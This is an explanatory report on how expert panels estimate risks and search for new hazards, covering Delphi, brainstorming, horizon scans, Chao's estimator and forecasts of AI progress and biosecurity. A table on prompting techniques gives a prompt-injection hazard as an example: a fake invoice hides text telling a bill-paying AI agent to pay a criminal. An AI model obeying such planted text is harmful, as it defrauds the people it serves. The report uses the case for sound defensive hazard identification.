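Suppose five experts estimate how many intrusions using AI-written malware an agency will record next year, and the true figure turns out to be 40. Their private estimates are 20, 30, 35, 50 and 90. In an open meeting, the expert with the estimate of 90 speaks first and sounds confident, and each of the others moves halfway towards 90 before answering.

| | Private first answers | The expert who thinks 90 speaks first |
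|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 20, 30, 35, 50, 90 | 55, 60, 62.5, 70, 90 |
| Average | 45 | 67.5 |
| Error of the average | 5 | 27.5 |

The experts in the meeting agree more closely, but the truth is now outside the range of their answers. A different first speaker could have helped. If the expert who thinks 35 had started, the average would have been 40. But the organiser can't know whom to call on first. Across all five possible first speakers, the average error is 9, compared with 5 for private answers.

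On yes-or-no questions, a few early mistakes can spread through the whole group. Suppose each of 25 people has a 60% chance of being right alone. The majority will be right about 85% of the time if they vote privately, but only about 69% of the time if they speak in turn and copy the leading answer whenever it is at least two votes ahead. Frey and van de Rijt report in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* that influence does make crowds less accurate when people decide one after another.

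Answers also converge when people don't speak to each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

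When students could see other people's answers, their own converged and they became more confident. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues say this undermines the wisdom of crowds, although the groups' error fell slightly. The main danger is that an official who sees the final answers will mistake close agreement for certainty.

A formula connects the group's error to the spread of its answers:

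Squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers

For the private answers in the malware example, the group's squared error (25) equals the average individual squared error (625) minus the variance of the answers (600). If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Becker cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that found this. Seeing other people's answers can therefore make experts more accurate on average without making the group's estimate more accurate.

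### Deferring to the most influential person

Becker also describes an experiment, first published in 2017, on what happens when some people have more influence than others. It placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In half the networks, everyone had the same number of contacts, while in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. People answered three times, seeing their contacts' average answer before each revision. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

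| Condition | Change in the error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| Equal influence | 10% lower |
| One central person, whose first answer pulled the group towards the truth | 43% lower |
| One central person, whose first answer pulled the group away from the truth | 19% higher |
| No information about others' answers | No significant change |

The equal networks improved because people who started closer to the truth tended to revise less, so the others moved towards them. Networks with a central person showed no reliable improvement overall, because the result depended on who that person was.

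The organisers assigned influence at random, so they tested the effect of influence, not rank. In real panels, senior people tend to have more influence. But in the conservation workshops, status was a poor predictor of accuracy, so deferring to the most eminent expert may be little better than deferring to one chosen at random.

Discussion can make some people more influential even when nobody is in charge. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, randomly assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question in an online chat for three minutes, and half saw one another's numerical estimates and revised their own four times. Discussion was more likely to improve a group's average if the most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of that average as the correct answer. But talkative people were hardly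 more accurate than quiet ones (the correlation was 0.05). The participants were anonymous strangers, so colleagues who know one another's rank might differ even more in influence.

### Discussing only what everyone knows

A group can also fail because the most useful facts never come up. Suppose four people have to choose between two candidates. The first has eight strengths and the second has five. Each person knows all five of the second candidate's strengths but only two of the first's eight, and each knows a different two. All four arrive preferring the second candidate, and they will discover their mistake only if they pool what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

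Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of students a similar task in 1985, with three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, more than 80% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had only part of it, fewer than a quarter did. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. The groups also mentioned many more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew.

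Simple probability partly explains why groups discuss shared facts more than facts only one member knows. If each member of a four-person group has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 94% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one has a 50% chance. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so a group can miss important facts even if no one suppresses a doubt.

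The experimenters arranged these facts to make first impressions misleading, which makes failure more likely than in many real meetings. But the problem is relevant to panels because they deliberately bring together people who know different things. Collecting private answers first won't solve it, because all four people would privately vote for the wrong candidate.

### Polarisation, and the value of several groups

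Polarisation is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Navajas, Niella and colleagues saw signs of it in an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, 2017). Everyone first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and afterwards everyone answered all eight alone again.

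Answers within each group converged, but the groups' averages moved further apart. Someone who saw only one group's answers would have seen them converge and missed the growing gap between groups.

Discussion helped when several groups' answers were combined. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Discussion seems to have reduced the errors that most people shared, which averaging can't remove, and averaging across groups then cancelled out errors that differed between them. A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers, so an organiser with only one panel would miss most of the benefit.

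Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, since it reduced the error by less than 3% on the four questions that people hadn't discussed. Navajas and colleagues also tried to reproduce the groups' answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident people, but the groups' actual answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

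### Why these findings can all be true

*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) identifies centralisation, the concentration of influence in a few people, as the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether social influence helps depends on both centralisation and the spread of the first answers.

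Becker and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb in which the organiser finds the share of people whose first answers are on the same side of the group's average as the truth. In the malware example, the private average is 45 and the truth is 40, so the experts who said 20, 30 and 35 are on the right side, a share of 60%. This share is also the chance that the group's average will improve, if everyone is equally likely to become the most influential person and the group moves only a little towards them. For example, if the other experts move a quarter of the way towards the first speaker, the average gets closer to 40 whenever one of those three speaks first. If they move halfway towards the expert who said 20, the average overshoots to 32.5, which is further from 40 than 45 was.

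Discussion improved the average in 69% of the groups where most people started on the right side, but in only 40% of those where most started on the wrong side. When people exchanged only numbers, the starting position made little difference. Across all questions, 54% of discussion groups and 45% of number-exchange groups improved, and neither result is clearly different from chance. An organiser can't use this pattern to choose a format, because that would require already knowing the answer.

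The effect of discussion therefore depends a lot on the question. Becker's equal networks improved because the more accurate people stuck to their answers, but some questions lead people to be confident in wrong answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, which tested a version of Delphi in the laboratory, reports that a group's accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer confidently but wrongly. Participants influenced one another substantially even though they were anonymous.

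The experiments also differed in what people could share: the Zurich students saw only numbers, while the groups of five could explain theirs. Becker adds that the Zurich experiment may have been too small to detect an improvement like the one in the larger networks. Hidden-profile experiments are designed so that most people start out favoring the wrong answer. The large improvement that Navajas and colleagues found came from combining several debates, not from any single debate.

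### How do meetings compare with structured formats?

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi did better than averaging the answers of people who never interacted in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, a record of 12 to 2 or better would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and a record of 5 to 1 or better about 11% of the time. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured formats.

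Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two studies that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left Delphi ahead of meetings by only three to one. They then ran their own comparison, in which 227 students in 44 groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000.

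The nominal groups answered privately, talked, and then answered privately again, much as in IDEA. In the prediction markets, people traded contracts whose final value depended on the correct answer, so the price served as the group's estimate.

| Format | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 |

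Delphi's error was 1.6 points (about 22%) lower than the meetings'. With only 11 groups per format, the overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two of the ten questions and never significantly worse. It was also the only format that significantly improved on the average of people's first answers. Participants liked meetings more than Delphi in most respects, but their confidence in their group's answers was highest in Delphi groups and lowest in meetings.

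The students had no bosses in the room, and each knew little that the others didn't, so deference and unshared information could do little harm. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse where these problems are present, but they didn't test this.

Most of the experiments on estimates, including all those whose numbers appear above, used questions whose answers the organisers already knew. People may behave differently when nobody will know the answer for years. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts, in which prediction markets did as well as Delphi. None of these comparisons measured how many new hazards a group could list.

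### Which safeguards have evidence?

There is good evidence for having people answer privately before they discuss a question, and doing so keeps a record of how much they disagreed before they influenced one another. In the experiments where interaction improved estimates, people answered alone first, so those experiments don't support opening with a free discussion.

There is also evidence for using several separate groups, though mainly from one large experiment. In that experiment, the agreed answers of just three groups were more accurate than the average of 15 people's first answers. People also answered privately after the debates, and using one person's private answer from each group gave an average error 26% lower than using everyone's from fewer groups. An organiser with 20 experts might therefore do better with four groups of five than with one group of 20, and could also see whether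 the groups reached different conclusions.

The evidence against seeking consensus is weaker. Navajas and colleagues found that the average of people's private answers after the debates was more accurate overall than the average of the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. These people had already tried to reach agreement, so the result supports asking for private answers afterwards but doesn't show that groups should avoid seeking consensus. IDEA asks for private answers after discussion and doesn't seek consensus, so experts are free to keep their original estimates, as the reef participants usually did.

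None of these measures ensures that a fact known to one person reaches the others. In the version of IDEA that Hanea and colleagues describe, experts also write down their reasons with their first estimates, and everyone sees them before the discussion. The hidden-profile research indirectly supports this practice, because groups that mentioned more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions.

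## Which format finds more hazards that nobody had listed?

Averaging improves estimates because people's errors partly cancel out, but in a search for new hazards, an item that only one person has thought of may be the most valuable on the list. Suppose each of ten experts independently has a 10% chance of thinking of a certain hazard. The hazard has a 65% chance of making the list if the organiser keeps everything that anyone names, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance if the organiser keeps only what most of the experts name.

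Keeping everything also lets in vague worries and mistakes. Reviewers can usually remove these easily later, but they can't assess a hazard that was never listed.

No experiment seems to have compared how many new hazards a structured panel and an open workshop find when given the same task. The closest evidence comes from research on brainstorming and software inspection, and it favours a mixture of the two, in which experts are free to name anything but write their lists alone before they meet.

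### Do people have more ideas together or alone?

The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming, in which a group calls out as many ideas as possible without criticising them. In 1957 he claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists test this by comparing groups with the same number of people working alone. They merge the lists from the people who worked alone and count duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The merged lists were longer in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

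Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. Group members might try less hard because nobody can tell who contributed what, or they might worry about what the others will think. They also have to take turns to speak, which psychologists call production blocking.

Low effort and worry about being judged both reduced the number of ideas, but neither explained most of the gap between groups and people working alone. Schoolboys had more ideas when they knew the researchers would assess each of them individually, but even then groups of four produced 32 ideas on average, compared with 84 from four boys working separately. In another experiment, students working alone had about 47 ideas per topic, but only about 26 if they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them. An organiser who wants unusual hazards should therefore avoid suggesting that anyone will grade the lists.

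The last experiment tested turn-taking. Students in groups of four had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was speaking, and had to wait until all the lights were off before speaking.

| How the four students worked | Different ideas, on average |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns and hearing one another | 38 |
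| In separate rooms, taking turns without hearing one another | 46 |
| In separate rooms, with lights they could ignore | 103 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106 |

Having to wait their turn cut people's output by about half or more, even when they couldn't hear the others. Each row covers only three sets of students, but the difference is much too large to be luck. The real groups weren't short of time either, since talk filled only 73% of their session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so they stop developing new ones while they wait. Nobody has to wait when everyone writes at the same time, which is a good reason to start with silent writing, as the nominal group technique does.

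The average quality of ideas was similar whether the schoolboys worked alone or in groups, so the format that produced more ideas also produced more good ones. Four boys working alone produced about 13 good ideas, compared with 3 from a group of four.

### How good are the best ideas?

Most of this research counted ideas or averaged their quality. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) instead judged groups by their best ideas, because a company would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones.

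In one experiment, 44 students with training in product design invented products for the student market. Each student tried two formats. In one, groups of four worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, each person worked alone for ten minutes, then met in a group of four for 20 minutes to share ideas and add more. A separate panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of the 443 ideas from 1 to 10.

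| Measure | Alone, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28 | 12 |
| Average rating of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average rating of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average rating of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

When people worked alone first, the average rating rose by about a quarter of a point, but the rating of the best ideas rose by more than three times as much. This is partly because the best idea in a larger set tends to be better. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 12 ideas will typically be 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 28 will be 2.0 above.

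The groups then lost most of this advantage when they chose their top five ideas, which were rated about the same as their average idea whichever format they used. A second panel, of potential customers, preferred the choices of the groups that had worked alone first, but only by 0.3 points. If experts are this poor at spotting their own best ideas, a group asked to cut its list of hazards to five could discard the most important ones.

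Osborn's followers also argue that people in a group improve on one another's ideas. Girotra and colleagues found that people working together did build on the previous idea more often, but the resulting ideas were no better.

The 2010 paper gives little support to Girotra's advice, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, that the very best idea needs "a pure brainstorming group". The article reports that the study's results varied much more in groups that worked together throughout, which would allow those groups to produce both the best ideas and the worst. But in the paper, the difference in variation was small, went in opposite directions for the two panels and was not statistically significant.

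### How far do business ideas resemble hazards?

In both cases a few items matter far more than the rest, and nobody knows in advance who will think of them. But a company can make its money from one great product and forget the other 27 ideas, while a safety team needs its list to cover as many serious hazards as possible, because the second or tenth worst could also cause a disaster. For this purpose, the number of different ideas is more relevant than the quality of the best one.

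The bigger difference is that any student can invent a product for a student's bedroom, while some hazards become visible only when specialists combine their knowledge. For example, a bank's fraud investigator may know that criminals give up on a certain scam because it takes too many hours of phone calls, and an AI researcher may know that a new model can make those calls. Neither would list the hazard alone. The brainstorming experiments gave people little chance to combine knowledge in this way, so they justify starting the meeting with everyone's written list, but not skipping it.

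### Do prompts help people find more?

Engineers usually give people some help when asking them what could go wrong. A checklist covers problems that have occurred before. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), participants go through a process step by step and combine each step with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". Scenario analysis traces the consequences of a change, while the fishbone method starts with a harm and maps its causes as branches of a diagram. Koessler and Schuett recommend scenario and fishbone analysis to AI companies for identifying risks, but suggest checklists mainly for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

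Here is how each might work for a company that lets an AI agent pay its bills.

| Technique | Prompt | A hazard it might bring to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Can outsiders send the agent instructions? | A fake invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay a criminal |
| Guide words | "Pay each supplier once" + "more" | After a network error, the agent pays everyone twice |
| Scenario analysis | Every company in the industry adopts the same agent. What happens next? | One faulty update stops payments across the industry |
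| Fishbone | The company's account is empty. How could that happen? | Staff gave the agent access to savings it didn't need |

A checklist covers only the hazards its writer knew about. With the fishbone method, people can find an unexpected cause, but they have to name the harm first. Scenario analysis can lead them to a harm that nobody had in mind, although they may follow only the consequences that seem natural to them.

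Researchers can test prompts in software inspection by counting how many known faults reviewers find. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, had 48 graduate students look for faults in descriptions of what a program should do. One described a cruise control for cars and contained 26 known faults, and another described a water-level monitor and contained 42. The students worked in teams of three, and each student read the document alone before the team met to collect the faults.

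Some teams had no prompts beyond a list of general types of fault. Others had a checklist, with the same questions for every member. In the remaining teams, each member had a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent types of data. (These scenarios were search instructions, unlike the imagined futures of scenario analysis.)

The teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the others, and teams with checklists did no better than teams with neither. A later paper by Porter and Votta, also called *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, found the same pattern among 18 professional developers. But the results of an independent replication, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), only partly matched the original, so organisers shouldn't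 count on a large benefit.

The scenarios gave more exact instructions than the checklist and also divided the work, and either difference could explain the result. Dividing the work is easy to copy in a search for hazards. One expert could work forwards from widespread use of an AI system, another backwards from a bank failure, and a third through the system's tasks with guide words. However, the experiments scored people only on faults the researchers already knew about, so they can't show which prompts are best for finding kinds of problem nobody has thought of. Letting experts list hazards without prompts first is a sensible precaution.

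The meetings after the private reading did not increase the total number of faults found. Teams found some new faults by talking, but they failed to report about as many that one member had already found. Organisers of a hazard search can prevent such losses by collecting the private lists before the meeting and deleting nothing from them during it.

An existing list of hazards can also serve as a prompt. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, showed seven experts a list of 85 risks from three speculative uses of AI, including a chatbot that imitates a dead person. The experts still added 19 more. Because every expert saw the list, nobody knows whether they would have found more or fewer without it.

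### What has conservation's annual scan found?

A horizon scan is a systematic search for emerging issues that are not yet widely known. The zoologist William Sutherland has led one on conservation every year since 2009. It looks for opportunities as well as threats, and it shows how an organiser can combine an open search with private scoring. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the latest round:

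1. The 26 participants each submitted two to five issues, after asking around 700 other people for suggestions. This produced 96 issues.
2. The organisers removed six that were outside the scan's scope and merged duplicates, which left 88.
3. Each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and its possible effect on biodiversity over the next five to ten years. Participants received the issues in different orders, so that tiredness wouldn't always affect the same ones.
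4. The highest-ranked issues went through to a workshop. The organisers dropped those that more than 55% of participants had already heard of, but anyone could argue for keeping a well-known issue or rescuing a low-ranked one. This left 35.
5. Participants researched four or five issues that they had not submitted themselves.
6. The group discussed each issue and then scored it again. The 15 with the best median ranks made the published list.

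One of the 15 issues is drones that trail fibre-optic cables. The front line in Ukraine may have 2,900 km of abandoned cable per kilometre, enough to trap and kill birds and livestock. Another is that weight-loss drugs could reduce demand for beef and so change land use. Five of the 15, including these two, came from people outside the panel. Asking widely for suggestions was therefore an important part of the search, and an AI developer that asks only its own advisers would lose this benefit. A wide search needn't be expensive, since *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) put the scan's whole annual budget at £9,000.

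The median ranks, like the vote in the nominal group technique, can exclude an issue that only one participant considers urgent. The chance to rescue an issue helps only if its supporter can persuade the others. Losing such an issue matters less for the scan, which aims to draw attention to a few good topics, than for a developer that needs a full list of hazards.

### How have the early topics turned out?

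*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviews the 15 topics from the first scan. Five seemed to have had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. That is a good record for topics chosen because few people knew about them, although the people judging the scan included its organisers. They also had no second list to compare it with, such as one written quickly by a single well-read ecologist. In the organisers' experience, specific issues, such as invasive lionfish spreading through the Atlantic, do better than vague ones.

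A warning can be reasonable even if the harm never happens. The 2016 scan included a warning that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 then banned such fishing for at least 16 years. If the ban holds, the harm may never happen. Sutherland and colleagues say they can't tell whether appearing in a scan changes what happens to an issue. The same scan listed artificial superintelligence, and in the 2026 look-back the organisers describe AI's development since then as rapid.

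None of this shows how much the scans missed. Of the 15 topics from the first scan, 11 (73%) had at least moderate effects. To find out what share of the important new issues the scan identified, someone would have to list every important issue that emerged over the decade. Those 11 topics would be half of the total if there were 22 such issues, but only a tenth if there were 110. According to the British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010*, the first list was meant to stimulate debate and not to be exhaustive.

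### How many hazards are still missing?

An organiser can get a rough answer from the overlap between experts' private lists. If the experts keep naming the same hazards, one more expert like them will probably add little. If most hazards appear on only one list, another expert would probably add several. The statistician Anne Chao published a formula based on this idea in 1984, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

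Estimated total = D + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

The estimated total number of hazards is D + f₁² ÷ (2f₂), where D is the number of distinct hazards across all the lists, f₁ is the number that exactly one expert named, and f₂ is the number that exactly two named. If a panel names 30 distinct hazards, with 12 on only one list and 6 on exactly two, the estimate is 30 + 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 42, so about 12 hazards are still missing.

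In the simplest case, every hazard is equally easy to think of. Let m be the average number of experts who name a hazard. If mentions are random and each expert has a small chance of naming any given hazard, the number of hazards with one mention should be about m times the number with none, and the number with two should be about m/2 times the number with one. Here 12 hazards have one mention and 6 have two, so m is 1, and about 12 hazards should have no mentions.

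Some hazards are easier to think of than others. If all the hazards in the example were equally easy, only two or three would have been on three or more lists, but 12 were. Obscure hazards are more likely to be missing from every list, so Chao's formula gives a minimum, even when the experts work independently. It is also imprecise with so few hazards, and the usual 95% interval in this example runs from about 33 to 75.

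The estimate also depends on what counts as the same hazard. Suppose the organiser decides that four hazards with one mention each are really two hazards, each described differently by two experts. That leaves 28 distinct hazards, 8 with one mention and 8 with two, and the estimate falls from 42 to 32. Someone should decide which hazards are the same before doing the calculation, preferably without knowing which choice would make the search look more complete.

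Experts must also write their lists separately. If they talk first, they will name more of the same hazards, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many are missing. Shared training and reading can also make the estimate much too low. If ten computer scientists copy the same 30 hazards from one report, no hazard has only one mention, so the formula estimates that nothing is missing, even though they might all have overlooked a danger to financial markets that any banker would see.

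The formula estimates how many hazards more experts of the same kind would add. An organiser can check for a shared blind spot by asking people from another field to make their own lists. If the formula estimates from computer scientists' lists that 12 hazards are missing, and a group of bankers then adds 25 good ones, the computer scientists had a blind spot, and other professions may find more.

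## How well have structured panels judged frontier AI risk?

Most structured panels on AI have estimated the probability of hazards already listed, so their record is little evidence of how well they would find new ones. Their forecasts with known outcomes so far are about what AI systems can do and how much they help people. The panels' estimates of catastrophe mostly run to 2030 or later, and nobody can score them yet.

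### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI progress surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

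| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four outcomes happened largely because AI models improved faster than people expected, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence in the experts' favour than one would be. If the questions had been independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts on AI progress by about 65 to one.

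The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

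Most individual forecasters would have been more accurate if they had followed a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a quantity stands at 100, has been growing by 5 a year, and reaches 110 two years later. Five forecasters predict 90, 100, 112, 125 and 150. Their forecasts are off by 17 on average, but the median is off by only 2. Extending the trend gives 110, the correct value. The institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities like this one, or unlikely events that did not happen. The median also can't remove a mistake that most participants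 share, such as expecting too much of green technology.

None of this justifies using such rules for catastrophes, because a rule that predicts no change will be correct every year until an unprecedented disaster happens.

### Forecasts about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI might affect the risk of a man-made epidemic, and published the results in 2025 as *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

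A later survey found the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had predicted before the results came in.

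| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30), median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17), median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people succeeding without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. However, a true success rate of 27% would almost never produce a result as low as 5.2%. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for choosing superforecasters over virologists.

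Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. Both errors matter for risk estimates, because a panel has to judge what models will be able to do and how much that will help someone trying to cause harm. The trial is evidence only about mid-2025 models, which are far behind today's.

The biological-risk study also included conditional forecasts. The median expert put the chance of a man-made epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

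Conditional forecasts like these appeal to policymakers because they show which developments and safeguards matter most. But it's unclear whether experts revise their estimates as forecast when the condition comes true. When Parry and colleagues first surveyed their 77 forecasters, o3 had already matched the virologists, yet the median probability of a large man-made outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's estimate without that condition. The new panel was made up of different people, nearly 40% of them superforecasters, and its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. Still, a policymaker who had planned for the predicted fivefold increase in risk would want to know why the new estimate didn't show it. Organisers could find out by asking the same experts again once the condition is met.

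Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after the laboratory trial. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so the results may not account for all of the convergence.

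### A panel that keeps forecasting

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should provide many more forecasts to score. It surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, attributes about half of the total variance in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. For example, if half the experts centre their forecasts on 10 and half on 20, all with a standard deviation of 5, the variance within each forecast is 25 and the variance between experts is also 25. In that case, reporting only the median would hide both the experts' uncertainty and their disagreement.

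One early result again suggests that the panel expected AI to progress too slowly. In the eighth wave, which began on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The research group METR measures this length by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

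Panelists have since revised their views slightly upwards. In the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, they estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The average rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about catastrophe?

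In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on various long-run risks were all close to zero. The results therefore don't support giving more weight to estimates of catastrophe from people who are good at forecasting AI progress.

One possible reason is that 38 questions measure an individual's skill too roughly to reveal a link. Another is that the short-run questions tested the wrong thing, since people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about whether it will kill them. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get feedback slowly and that good early indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

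In April and May 2023, the institute's next project brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply in this way about the danger. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the causes of their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

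| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups disagreed, since each could summarise the other's case well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* traces much of the disagreement to broader worldviews. The skeptics distrusted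 arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

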